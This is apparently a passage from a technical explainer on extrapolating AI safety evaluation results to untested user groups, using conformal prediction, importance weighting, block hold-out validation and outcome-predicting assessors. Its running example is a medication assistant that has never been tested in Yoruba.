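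w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)), where x is the new input

The margin is the smallest error such that errors up to that size make up at least 1 − α of the total weight. Suppose the errors of 9, 12 and 20 came from long conversations, which get three times the weight of single questions. For a new long conversation, the total weight is 18, with 6 from the single questions, 9 from the three long conversations and 3 from the new one. Errors up to 12 make up 67% of the total and errors up to 20 make up 83%, so the margin for 80% coverage rises from 12 to 20. A 90% interval has no limits, because the new conversation accounts for the remaining 17%.

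Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each described by five features. They randomly split the data 5,000 times and created a shift by resampling the test points to make some feature values more common.

| Test data | Weights | Average coverage (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix | none | 90.2% |
| Shifted mix | none | 82.2% |
| Shifted mix | true weights | 90.8% |
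| Shifted mix | estimated with a classifier | 91.0% |

The weights corrected the average coverage, but it varied more from split to split because weighting reduces the effective sample size. The setting was also favourable because there were only five features and every target input lay within the support of the tested inputs, as importance weighting requires.

In the experiment, a type of classifier called a random forest was sometimes certain that an input came from the shifted set, which made the weight infinite, so the researchers kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. This was reasonable for overlapping populations, but it would hide the medication assistant's problem with group D. A classifier would recognise Yoruba conversations almost perfectly, and the cap would hold their weight at 0.99/0.01 = 99. If the developer calibrated on 2,700 tested items with an average weight of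 about 1, a new Yoruba conversation would have only 3.5% of the total weight. The software would then report a finite 90% interval based entirely on errors in English and Spanish. Without the cap, the interval would correctly have no limits.

*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes weighted conformal prediction as the standard tool for covariate shift, and studies the stronger guarantee that coverage is adequate for the particular calibration set used. In its example, inputs from one region are about 21 times as common in the target distribution as in the tested one, while the ratio elsewhere is about 1. With bounds that scale with the largest ratio, the calibration set is effectively 21 times smaller, so 2,700 items would count as about 129.

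### Confidence that falls with distance

Importance weights correct for a shift that the evaluator knows or can estimate. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out how much coverage an *unknown* shift can cost. Before looking at the data, the evaluator gives each calibration input a weight between 0 and 1, with higher weights for inputs that should resemble the new one. The new input has a weight of 1. Then:

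coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ × d(Z, Zⁱ), with w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Z is the sequence of calibration inputs and their results, followed by the new input and its result. Zⁱ is the same sequence with the i-th pair and the new pair swapped. The *total variation distance* d is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. If the data are exchangeable, swapping does not change the distribution of the sequence, so every distance is 0 and no coverage is lost.

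For independent data, d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most twice the distance between the distributions that produced the two swapped pairs. If that distance is the same for every calibration input, a 90% interval has guaranteed coverage of at least about 88% at a distance of 0.01, 80% at 0.05 and 50% at 0.2. At 0.45, this version of the bound gives no guarantee. These figures hold for any predictor and any shape of data distribution.

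Giving distant inputs lower weights reduces the loss of coverage, but it also reduces the effective sample size and usually widens the interval. If all the weights are zero, no coverage is lost, but the interval is infinite.

When data change over time, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) suggests giving recent data more weight. Barber and colleagues bound the loss of coverage when each result has ρ times the weight of the next, more recent one. If every step back in time adds at most ε to the distance, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, the loss is at most 2 percentage points.

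The formula for a sudden change is useful if the developer replaces the assistant's underlying model. Older results may then be useless, but the loss is at most ρᵏ after k results from the new model. For ρ = 0.99, the loss is at most 37 percentage points after 100 new results and 5 after 300.

Barber and colleagues tested fixed weights on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. Ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target had 85.2% coverage, and giving recent records more weight raised it to 89.0%. When the researchers shuffled the records, which made them exchangeable, the ordinary method had 89.9% coverage.

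Their election experiment is closer to the problem of an untested group. They used data from 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict how much the Democratic vote changed between 2016 and 2020 in 1,957 counties elsewhere in the United States. The ordinary method's intervals contained the true change in 74.3% of those counties, again with a 90% target. Giving more weight to counties with similar demographics raised coverage to 82.0%. Using the same weights to fit the prediction model raised it to 84.0%, which recovered more than half of the lost coverage but was still below the target.

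### Why evaluators usually can't measure the distance

The distances in the theorem compare whole distributions of inputs and results, not just embeddings of inputs, and nobody has results for group D. An evaluator who uses embedding distances to set the weights is therefore assuming that inputs with similar embeddings also have similarly distributed results.

The developer can at least compare the inputs. But if a classifier can perfectly separate Yoruba conversations from everything in the test, the total variation distance between the two is 1, and the bound places no limit on the error.

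A sharper version of the theorem replaces the full data with the sizes of the surrogate's errors. If those sizes have the same distribution in Yoruba as in English, there is no loss of coverage, even though the languages are easy to tell apart. Conformal prediction can therefore work after a large but irrelevant change, but the developer would need scored Yoruba answers to find out whether the change from English to Yoruba is irrelevant.

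Barber and colleagues acknowledge that if a new input comes from a distribution unlike that of the calibration data, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions. They leave open whether an evaluator could tell from the data that the coverage loss is likely to be large. The loss is also added to the miss rate, which is a problem for strict targets. With a 99.9% coverage target, a loss of one percentage point raises the permitted miss rate elevenfold, from 0.1% to 1.1%.

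### Why no method can cover every input

Even when the data are exchangeable, the guarantee holds only on average over new inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. If the ranges are correct for 95% of patients overall, they could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are correct for more than 95% of older patients. Patients would want *conditional coverage*, a 95% chance of a correct range for someone with exactly their characteristics.

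Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible distribution. Any method that did would produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input, except for specific inputs that recur with positive probability. Results might jump at exactly the input in question, and a finite data set can't rule this out because it will almost never contain that input. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) states more bluntly that such a method must produce a trivial prediction set. A Lipschitz condition would rule out jumps, but the evaluator would have to justify assuming it.

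A natural compromise is to require coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. Ordinary conformal prediction can do this if the evaluator lowers the overall miss rate from α to α × δ. For example, 95% coverage in every group with at least 5% of the inputs requires 99.75% coverage overall, because the 0.25% of inputs that are missed could all fall in one group and make up 5% of it. The intervals must therefore be much wider. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it must cover every possible group of that size.

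The 99.75% has to hold for the target distribution, and a calibration set without Yoruba conversations can't establish that, even though the calculation seems to fit Group D's 5% share of use.

The impossibility result matters less for one group that the developer can name in advance, because the developer can calibrate on a sample from that group. The lowest miss rate that n calibration inputs can support is 1/(n + 1), so 19 scored Yoruba conversations are enough for a 95% interval for the next one. The margin would be the largest of the 19 errors, which might be too wide to be useful. With no Yoruba conversations, the guaranteed interval for a harm score is 0 to 100, just as the assumption-free range for D's failure rate is 0% to 100%.

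### An alarm calibrated on failures

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, combine nearest neighbours with conformal prediction to warn that a robot is about to do something unsafe. Their method calibrates only on failures, so a low failure rate doesn't make the guarantee trivial:

1. A person watches the robot and stops each run that becomes unsafe. The robot's state at that moment (such as its position, tilt and speed) becomes one of N recorded failures.
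2. For each recorded failure, compute the distance to the nearest other one.
3. Sort these distances and take the one in position (1 − ε)(N + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. In later runs, raise an alarm whenever the robot's state is within the threshold of any recorded failure.

On average, the alarm misses at most a share ε of the future runs that become unsafe. This holds for any measure of distance, although a poor measure causes more false alarms. With 25 recorded failures, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/26, or about 4%.

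The researchers tested the alarm on a simulated drone whose control program didn't know where the obstacles were. They used a version of the alarm that also accounts for the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduced false alarms. The drone crashed in 52% of the original runs. With ε set to 20% and the drone stopping at each alarm, it crashed in 4% of 50 new runs.

They also tried an alarm based only on distance from *safe* states, much like Roschewitz and Glocker's distance check. It stayed within the guaranteed miss rate but raised many false alarms, because new starting positions could be far from any recorded safe run.

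In another test, the drone steered by camera, and a person judged 45 of 200 simulated runs unsafe. The average miss rate stayed below ε with each of four ways of turning images into numbers, but the number of false alarms varied considerably.

The guarantee holds only while the control program and conditions stay the same. In one experiment, researchers voided the guarantee by changing the program so that it always avoided the flagged region, and the drone still crashed in 36% of runs. The new program took the drone to different states, often along the edge of the region, where the earlier failures were poor predictors of new ones. A safer design kept the original program until it predicted an alarm, then switched to a backup that steered towards previously safe paths. With this design, the drone crashed in 6% of runs.

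The researchers also made 30 flights with a real drone, using a controller they had modified based on simulated runs. The drone avoided some of the earlier unsafe behaviour, such as flying through a ladder, but its danger score sometimes crossed the threshold, which hadn't happened in simulation. Feldman and colleagues attribute this to differences between the simulator and the real drone.

The developer of the medication assistant could build a similar alarm from the 21 recorded failures and send flagged conversations to a pharmacist. To catch 90% of failures, the threshold would be the 20th smallest of the 21 distances. But the 90% applies only to failures in the tested mix. Long English conversations account for 29% of the recorded failures but about 47% of those expected from groups A to C in use, so the developer would have to reweight the recorded failures even without group D. Failures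 in Yoruba might be far from the recorded ones. And if the developer retrained the assistant to avoid the 21 failures, the guarantee would no longer apply, as with the modified drone.

### Allowing for differences nobody measured

Importance weights correct only for differences that the evaluator's features capture. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) identifies two kinds of difference that the features miss. Some facts are missing from the text, such as the age of a patient who doesn't mention it. Others are in the text but are lost when a model converts the text into numbers, as doses might be in an embedding.

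Lin and colleagues limit the resulting error by assuming how strong the omitted variables are:

error in the adjusted estimate ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

Evaluators can estimate two of these quantities from data. σ is the typical error when predicting results from the measured features, and ν² is the average squared importance weight. The other three describe the omitted variables:

- C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in results that the omitted variables would explain.
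- C_D² is the proportion by which they would increase the average squared weight.
- ρ describes how closely their effects on the results and on the weights go together.

If the measured feature is the group, σ is about 0.088 and ν about 1.06 for groups A to C. Suppose C_Y² and C_D² are both 10%, and ρ is at its maximum of 1. The three unknown quantities, ρ, C_Y and C_D, then multiply to 0.1, and the error is at most 0.9 percentage points. The estimated failure rate is 1.0%, so the true rate could be as high as 1.9%, before accounting for sampling error. If C_Y² and C_D² are both 30%, the true rate could be as high as 3.8%.

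The researchers tried the bound on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model. They used its results on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, to estimate its performance on altered versions of the problems. Some alterations changed only surface details such as the numbers, while others changed the logic. The standard adjusted estimate was too optimistic in both cases, and more so when the logic had changed. As the researchers increased the assumed strength of the omitted variables, the worst-case estimate eventually matched the true performance. But they used the true results to find the matching strength, so the experiment doesn't show that an evaluator would have chosen that strength beforehand.

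When those results aren't available, Lin and colleagues suggest choosing a plausible strength by hiding some measured features and calculating how much they matter. The developer could hide conversation length, for example, and assume that unmeasured differences are at most as important. The data can't confirm that assumption, and there is no obvious default value for the strength. When the researchers used the bound to train models, the best assumed value for ρ × C_Y × C_D was about 0.8 on a data set about emotion and 0.06 on one about hate speech.

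A small ν can also mislead. Several simpler language models in the study represented the original problems and those with changed logic as almost perfectly overlapping, although the two sets were known to differ. When the features don't capture a difference, the weights are nearly equal, so the correction seems unnecessary even though this is when it is most incomplete. The bound also requires overlapping support, so it can't replace tests on group D.

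The table compares the methods, with signs that an assumption has failed or that the guarantee is too weak to use.

| Method | Assumption | Guarantee | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | New and calibration inputs are exchangeable | Target coverage on average | A classifier can tell new inputs from calibration inputs |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Covariate shift, overlapping support and accurate weights | Target coverage on average over the target mix | Extreme or capped weights, a small effective sample or infinite intervals |
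| Conformal prediction with fixed weights | The evaluator sets weights in advance, and highly weighted data resemble the new input | Target coverage minus a weighted sum of distances | Low coverage on newly scored inputs |
| Calibration within one group | The sample represents that group's future inputs | Target coverage on average within the group | Too few scored inputs for a finite interval |
| Nearest-neighbour alarm | Future failures come from the same system and conditions | At most a share ε of failures without an alarm, on average | Missed failures above ε, or any change to the system |
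| Omitted-variable bound | Overlapping support, and omitted variables no stronger than assumed | A worst-case average loss | Nearly equal weights despite a known difference, or true results worse than the bound |

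## Testing the extrapolation on groups held out whole

Every method so far relies on some assumption about group D that the developer's 2,700 test results cannot confirm. But the developer can check how well a method predicts a tested group without using that group's results. For example, the developer can predict the failure rate for the long English conversations in group C from the results for groups A and B, then compare the prediction with the measured rate of 3%. This is *block hold-out*, a form of validation that withholds whole groups of related inputs instead of inputs picked at random.

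### Why random hold-out flatters an extrapolator

Standard validation withholds a random share of the items, often a fifth, and scores the predictions for them. This is a sensible way to estimate performance on inputs like the tested ones, but it overstates how well an extrapolator works beyond them, because nearly every withheld item closely resembles some of the remaining ones.

Suppose the evaluators wrote ten variants of every prompt and withhold a random fifth of all items. A withheld item will almost always have a variant among the remaining items, because the chance that the other nine were all withheld too is about 0.2⁹, or 1 in 2 million. A method that copies the result of the nearest variant will therefore look accurate even if it is useless for new prompts.

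The Gaussian process from the earlier example, with a prior standard deviation of 2 points and a length scale of 1, shows how large the effect can be. The standard deviation of its predictions is 0.2 points at distance 0.1 from the tested point and 2.0 points at distance 2. If random hold-out checks predictions only at distance 0.1 and the target inputs are at distance 2, the validation error will be about a tenth of the error on the target inputs, even if the kernel is exactly right.

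### Withholding a whole group

Block hold-out puts the withheld items about as far from the remaining ones as the target inputs are from the test:

1. Divide the tested inputs into groups that differ in the way the target inputs differ from the test, for example by language, length or subject.
2. Withhold one group completely. Its results must not influence the distance measure, the length scale or the prior.
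3. Predict the group's failure rate from the remaining groups.
4. Record the error, and the distance from the withheld group to the nearest remaining one.
5. Repeat for every group and plot error against distance.
6. Find the largest distance at which the errors are still tolerable, and make no claim about inputs beyond it.

Suppose the method for the medication assistant is to copy the nearest group's failure rate, where distance is again the number of attributes that differ.

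| Withheld group | Nearest remaining group | Predicted rate | Measured rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: single questions in English | B and C, averaged | 2.0% | 0.5% | 1.5 points too high |
| B: single questions in Spanish | A | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.5 points too low |
| C: long conversations in English | A | 0.5% | 3.0% | 2.5 points too low |

All three errors are at distance 1, so the plot has no data on larger distances. Group D is one step from C, so it seems to be just inside the range the developer has checked. If the error for D is no larger than the largest in the table, D fails at most 5.5% of the time. This matches the earlier Lipschitz limit because both come from the gap between A and C. However, the prediction for C was also six times too low, and if the 3% prediction for D is too low by the same factor, D fails 18% of the time. The overall failure rate would be 1.23% if D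 fails 5.5% of the time and 1.85% if it fails 18% of the time. Three groups are too few to show whether errors grow by addition or by multiplication.

Some of the error is also due to chance. The gap between A and B is about one standard error, so the method may have predicted B well. The gap between A and C is about two standard errors.

The developer can estimate how many groups it would need from a rough version of the conformal argument. If groups are exchangeable, the probability that the next group's error is no larger than the largest error among n tested groups is about n/(n + 1). This is 75% with three groups and reaches 95% with 19. The number of items in each group doesn't affect these probabilities.

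Exchangeability is also doubtful here because developers often leave a group untested for a reason. If nobody on the team reads Yoruba, the team probably did less to make the assistant safe in Yoruba, so D could be harder to predict than any group it tested.

### Evidence from forest maps

Ecologists have faced this problem for longer, because they measure forests at scattered plots and estimate the rest from satellite images. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict the mass of living trees in central Africa, using inventories of 11.8 million trees. The model appeared to explain more than half of the variation when they tested it on randomly withheld plots, but it explained almost none when the withheld plots were well away from the training plots.

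Nearby plots have similar trees, climate and satellite readings. A flexible model can use the readings to infer roughly where a plot is and predict the same value as for its neighbours. This improves the model's score when the test plots are held out at random, but it doesn't help in a region without any plots. A model can use the embedding of a benchmark question in the same way, since the embedding shows which benchmark the question came from.

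Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, turned this concern into a rule for where a map can make claims, which they call the *area of applicability*:

1. Put all the predictors, such as rainfall and elevation, on a common scale, and give more weight to those that matter most to the model.
2. For each new location, compute the distance to the nearest training point in this space, and divide it by the average distance between training points.
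3. Compute the same figure for each training point, using only training points from other validation groups.
4. Take the largest of these figures, after removing outliers, as the cut-off. Locations beyond it are outside the area of applicability.

In their simulations, the error inside the area was similar to the validation error, but the validation error did not apply outside it. The rule resembles Roschewitz and Glocker's distance check, but that check counts distant inputs as wrong, while this rule gives no estimate for them.

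Both the size of the area and the error that applies inside it depend on how the researchers form the validation groups. With random groups, every training point has a close neighbour in another group, so the cut-off is low and the area is small. Withholding whole regions gives a larger area but also a larger error. If an evaluator reported the area from whole regions with the error from random groups, neither test would support the claim.

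### Predicting which questions a language model gets right

An *assessor* is a separate model that learns from past results to predict whether a system will succeed on a given input. Zhou and colleagues trained assessors for 15 language models and compared random hold-out of questions with two kinds of block hold-out, one withholding whole tasks and the other withholding whole benchmarks, which often contain several tasks.

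They tried three kinds of assessor. One used the demand ratings described earlier, plus a rating of how hard it is to guess the answer. Another used text embeddings. The third was Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that they fine-tuned on the text of the questions.

The researchers measured *discrimination* with the AUC, which here is the probability that a question the system got right has a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. They measured *calibration* with the average gap between the predicted chance of success and the observed share of successes. An assessor that predicts 51% for every success and 49% for every failure has perfect discrimination but poor calibration. The averages in the table give more weight to the more accurate language models.

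| Measure | Withheld | Demand ratings | Text embeddings | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (higher is better) | Random questions | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| AUC | Whole tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| AUC | Whole benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | Random questions | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Calibration error | Whole tasks | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
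| Calibration error | Whole benchmarks | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

Under random hold-out, the fine-tuned model's AUC was about as high as that of the demand ratings, and the embeddings' AUC was only slightly lower. When whole benchmarks were withheld, the embeddings discriminated no better than chance. The drop was largest for strong models. For GPT-4o, the AUC of the embedding-based assessor fell from 0.85 to 0.40, so GPT-4o was more often wrong on the questions the assessor rated it more likely to answer correctly.

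A value that far below 0.5 may partly result from how the test works. Suppose a model gets 90% right on one benchmark and 50% on another. An assessor that has learned only averages will predict 90% for the hard benchmark when that benchmark is withheld, and 50% for the easy one when that is withheld. If the researchers pooled the predictions for all the benchmarks before computing the AUC, such an assessor would score below 0.5 without misjudging any individual question. The embeddings were also averages of word vectors from GloVe, an old and simple method, and better embeddings might have kept the predictions accurate further from the training data.

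The demand ratings did best on new benchmarks, but their calibration error also more than tripled, to almost 4 percentage points. An error of that size is small for a model that gets 70% of questions right, but it would make the estimate nearly useless for the medication assistant, whose failure rate in groups A to C is 1.0%.

The ratings also transferred less well for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The AUC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.81 on withheld tasks to 0.71 on withheld benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.85 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to gaps in the data, since the 20 benchmarks miss many combinations of demands and include few questions hard enough for the best models. They expect filling these gaps to raise results on new benchmarks to the level of random hold-out, but they have not tested this.

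### How much of the work an assessor can clear

A developer could use an assessor just to find the inputs that the system can safely handle, and send the rest to a person. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) measure this in *PredictaBoard* with the *predictably valid region*. They sort the inputs by predicted chance of success and accept as many as possible from the top while keeping the error rate among the accepted inputs below a chosen limit. The size of the region is the share of inputs accepted.

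Suppose a system gets 750 of 1,000 questions right, including 360 of the 400 with the highest predictions. With a 10% error limit, the region covers at least 40% of the questions. A more accurate system could have a smaller region if nobody can predict which of its answers will be right.

The researchers combined 41 language models with four kinds of embedding and three kinds of classifier, giving 492 model-assessor pairs. They trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, and tested them on the rest and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that mostly test reasoning.

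Even on familiar questions, most assessors did about as well as random guessing or a constant prediction, and only a few reached an AUC near 0.7. With an error limit of 20%, the best pairs had a large region, but it shrank sharply at 10% and was close to zero below 5%. Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, especially for calibration.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also found that the best pairs on MMLU-Pro were not the best on BIG-Bench Hard, and suggest that the pairs that look best on familiar questions may not generalise best. But the three versions of GPT-4o had no results on BIG-Bench Hard, and one of them was in the best pair on MMLU-Pro at the 20% limit, so the list of best pairs would have changed however well the pairs generalised.

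The region is also easier to measure than to use, because its cut-off is set using the system's actual results on the data in question, even for the new benchmark. A developer with no Yoruba results would have to carry over a cut-off from English, and with poor calibration, a predicted 95% may no longer mean that 95% of answers are right. The figures for BIG-Bench Hard therefore overstate how well the assessors would perform in real use.

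In an earlier study, *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) tried to reduce the number of questions needed to train an assessor for a new model. They trained a general assessor on the results of older models, and described each new model to it using the model's right and wrong answers to only 100 reference questions. On familiar kinds of question, this worked nearly as well as training a separate assessor on the new model's answers to thousands of questions. Reference questions picked at random worked about as well as carefully chosen ones.

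The researchers then withheld whole kinds of question, such as arithmetic, causal reasoning or law, and predictions generally got worse. On some splits, even the separate assessors did poorly, although they had learned from the new model's results on all the other kinds. On others, the general assessor did worse than a simpler one that ignored either the older models or the new one, which suggests that the general assessor had overfitted its training questions.

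The study raises the possibility that language models are inherently hard to predict on unfamiliar questions. Zhou and colleagues' later results with demand ratings suggest that the embeddings were at least part of the problem, though the two studies used different questions and models.

### Changing the benchmark or the programming language

When a method predicts poorly in a block hold-out test, the withheld group may be hard for any method to predict, or hard only for a method that has never seen it. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, report enough results to separate these two effects. They had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then give a yes-or-no verdict on whether each program was correct. The researchers tried to predict whether each verdict was right and whether each program would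 pass its tests.

In some tests they switched benchmarks, from the algorithm puzzles in LiveCodeBench to the practical tasks in BigCodeBench or the reverse. In others they switched between Python, C++ and Java versions of the same problems. Each model wrote ten programs per problem, and the researchers kept all the programs for a problem, in every language, on the same side of the split so that a predictor couldn't succeed by memorizing the problem.

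The table shows the AUC for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts. Confidence is the probability the model gave to its own verdict. The probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states. The targeted probe uses only the small part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. To find this part, the researchers copied pieces of the hidden state from one run into another and checked whether the second run's verdict changed to match the first's.

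| Training and test data | Confidence | Probe | Targeted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same programming language | 0.644 | 0.761 | 0.758 |
| Different programming language | 0.643 | 0.668 | 0.728 |
| LiveCodeBench for both | 0.672 | 0.699 | 0.740 |
| LiveCodeBench, then BigCodeBench | 0.552 | 0.480 | 0.485 |
| BigCodeBench for both | 0.555 | 0.639 | 0.579 |

The confidence score falls from 0.672 to 0.552 on the new benchmark, BigCodeBench, because the verdicts there are harder to predict this way. Even when the researchers tune it on BigCodeBench, it reaches only 0.555. The probe falls to 0.480, which is a failure to transfer, because a probe trained on BigCodeBench gets 0.639. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by comparing the result for a withheld group with what the same method achieves after training on that group.

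The targeted probe's performance dropped much less than the ordinary probe's when the programming language changed. It consistently beat the best of the other methods for Qwen3-Coder, but not for gpt-oss. No method predicted verdicts reliably across benchmarks for both models, so a signal that still works after one kind of change may not work after another.

Predictions of whether a *program* was correct carried over between benchmarks much better, but mostly because the predictors detected which problems were hard. When the programming language changed, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.81 across all programs, but fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 when Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem. An assessor for the medication assistant could have the same weakness. It might correctly rate long conversations as riskier. That would help to estimate a group's failure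 rate, but would be little help in deciding which of two long conversations a pharmacist should check.

### Safety results

Most of this evidence concerns right and wrong answers. One safety example comes from the PAN 2026 text-analysis competition, where participants classified the written reasoning of AI systems as safe or unsafe. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026), a report on a single entry, describes a fine-tuned classifier that scored a macro F1 of 0.834 in validation and 0.448 on the competition's test. Macro F1 averages the classifier's performance on the two classes. If the classes are equally common, always answering "safe" scores 0.33.

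The validation data came from the same population as the training data, where the reasoning averaged 8,000 to 12,000 characters and was all in one language. The test examples averaged 424 characters and were in more than 15 languages. As with group D, language and length changed together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

| Method | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on 28 features | 0.502 | 0.362 |
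| Rules that look for refusals | 0.624 | 0.350 |
| Word frequencies | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Fine-tuned language model (XLM-RoBERTa) | 0.834 | 0.448 |

The two methods with the highest validation scores also had the two highest test scores, so these figures don't show the inverse relationship that Condrey reports. But the test scores were very different from the validation scores, and the top two methods swapped places.

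A companion task, telling AI-written solutions from human ones, shows one way this can happen. All the training examples were about mathematics, and 84% of the test examples were about other subjects. One feature was the presence of a "Final Answer" label that a particular model tends to add. The label appeared in 93.6% of the relevant training examples and in none of the test examples. A feature like this improves the score on a random validation set, but withholding all the solutions from that model would probably have exposed it. Removing such features didn't solve the problem. Condrey added measures of vocabulary that should apply to any subject, and these raised the validation score by 0.172 but the test score by only 0.009.

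Government institutes have tested more directly whether safe behaviour carries over between languages. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led an exercise with partners from several other countries and the EU, published as *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). They tested two open models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about five types of harm. The strength of the models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The reliability of automated judges, compared with human reviewers, also varied.

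The variation between judges matters for block hold-out because an evaluator who withholds a language needs accurate results for it to check the prediction. If a judge misses unsafe answers in Swahili, an underestimate of the rate of unsafe answers will look correct. The exercise measured each language instead of predicting one from the others, but an evaluator could use results like these to predict each of the ten languages, which did not include Yoruba, from the other nine.

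*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) examines a related decision, choosing the safest of several models. It uses HELM Safety results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories. Bhatti and Vaddina picked the model that caused the least harm on some of the requests, then compared it with the best model on the rest. When they chose from all 44 models, their pick caused about 3 percentage points more harm than the best model if the withheld requests were selected at random, and about 11 points more if whole categories were withheld. In every withheld part, at least one model caused no harm, but the developer could not have known which.

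The added harm also varied with the categories withheld, from 1.3 to 11.8 points when there were only two models to choose from. In a follow-up on seven other collections of safety data, only three passed a statistical test that the researchers had fixed in advance. These figures measure the added harm from choosing a poor model, not the error in a predicted failure rate. But they suggest that even the ranking of models by safety can change in a new category, so a claim that a model is "safer than the alternatives" needs a block test as much as a claim that it "fails 1% of the time" does.

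### Withholding models instead of inputs

Developers also want to use the results of weaker models to predict how a new, stronger one will do. The 100-instance study did this with GPT-4, using only older OpenAI models to train its general assessor. Two 2026 papers on predicting a model's full benchmark score from a few questions disagree about how many earlier models this requires. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found that their method did poorly with very few earlier models and did best against competing methods with 30 or 50. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ZipBench*, use only six, and create artificial models by having subsets of the six vote on each answer. They report average errors of 0.2 to 2 percentage points on models they had not used to choose the questions. But they accept an artificial model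 only if its accuracy falls between that of the weakest and strongest real models, so the extra data can't show how a model better than all six would behave. Cordero Encinar and colleagues' test, which predicted the top ten models' results from those of weaker models, is closer to what a developer needs. That test and both papers cover only questions that earlier models had already answered.

### Asking developers to predict withheld evaluations

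In the studies above, the researchers who made the predictions also had the results. In a post for GovAI, Chan proposes separating the two roles with *prediction evaluations*, in which developers must predict how their model will behave in evaluations they have not seen. An outside evaluator can then compare the predictions with the results, which tests the developer's understanding of the model as well as the model itself.

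Suppose an outside evaluator has 300 Yoruba conversations, and the developer of the medication assistant predicts a 3% failure rate for them by using group C's rate. If the assistant fails in 60 of them, the true rate is around 20%, and regulators have good reason to distrust the developer's estimates for other untested groups. If it fails in 10, the developer has correctly predicted the failure rate for one difficult group.

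The Brier score, a common choice, can be misleading when failures are rare. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect. If 1% of answers are unsafe, a developer who predicts a 1% chance of failure for every input scores 0.0099, and one who predicts no failures scores 0.0100. Both scores look excellent, though neither developer has identified any failures. *PredictaBoard* also includes a rescaled version that gives 0 for always predicting the average and 1 for perfect predictions, which makes the lack of skill obvious. For group rates, the evaluator should also ask for a range, and penalise ranges that are too wide as well as those that miss the actual rate.

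The proposal has limits that better scoring can't remove. A good record shows skill only on evaluations like the withheld ones. If the outside evaluator's tests resemble the developer's own, the exercise is no better than random hold-out. An evaluation also stops being a fair test of prediction once its results are known, so evaluators need a steady supply of new ones. A developer can do well by privately building and running a similar test, such as one on Yoruba conversations. This would be good for patients, but it wouldn't show that the developer can predict results for a group it hasn't tested. A model can also be predictable without being safe, since an assistant with a correctly predicted failure rate of 20% still fails that often. Predicting how the model will perform after release is a further step, because someone has to check those predictions against real traffic.

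### What a withheld group can reveal

Withholding a group can reveal that a method relies on near-duplicates, or on a feature that works in only one group. It can also reveal that a distance measure leaves out something important, as long as the tested groups differ in that respect. For example, if the developer uses an embedding that doesn't capture conversation length, group C will look much like group A, and withholding C will show that the prediction for C is far too low.

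Holding out whole groups cannot expose a problem with something that never varies in the test. If no tested question mentions a medicine sold only in Nigeria, no way of dividing the 2,700 items will show how the assistant handles one. The method also cannot show how bad a group's worst inputs are, because the prediction is only for an average rate.

Combinations are a less obvious gap. Group C shows the effect of long conversations and group B the effect of a language other than English, but no tested group has both. The failure rate in D should be about 3.5% if the effects add and about 6% if they multiply, before allowing for any difference between Spanish and Yoruba. Withholding A, B or C wouldn't show which is right. The developer could test long conversations in Spanish, for which reviewers are probably easier to find, and check which rule predicts the result.

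Withheld groups also lose value with repeated use. If the developer tries 20 prediction methods and keeps the one that comes closest on group C, that method's error on C is no longer a fair guide to its error elsewhere, because the developer used C to choose it. Campos and colleagues avoided this by fixing each method's settings before looking at the shifted data. A developer with enough groups can leave one out of all the comparisons and test only the chosen method on it, once.

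## Forecasting deployment rates before release

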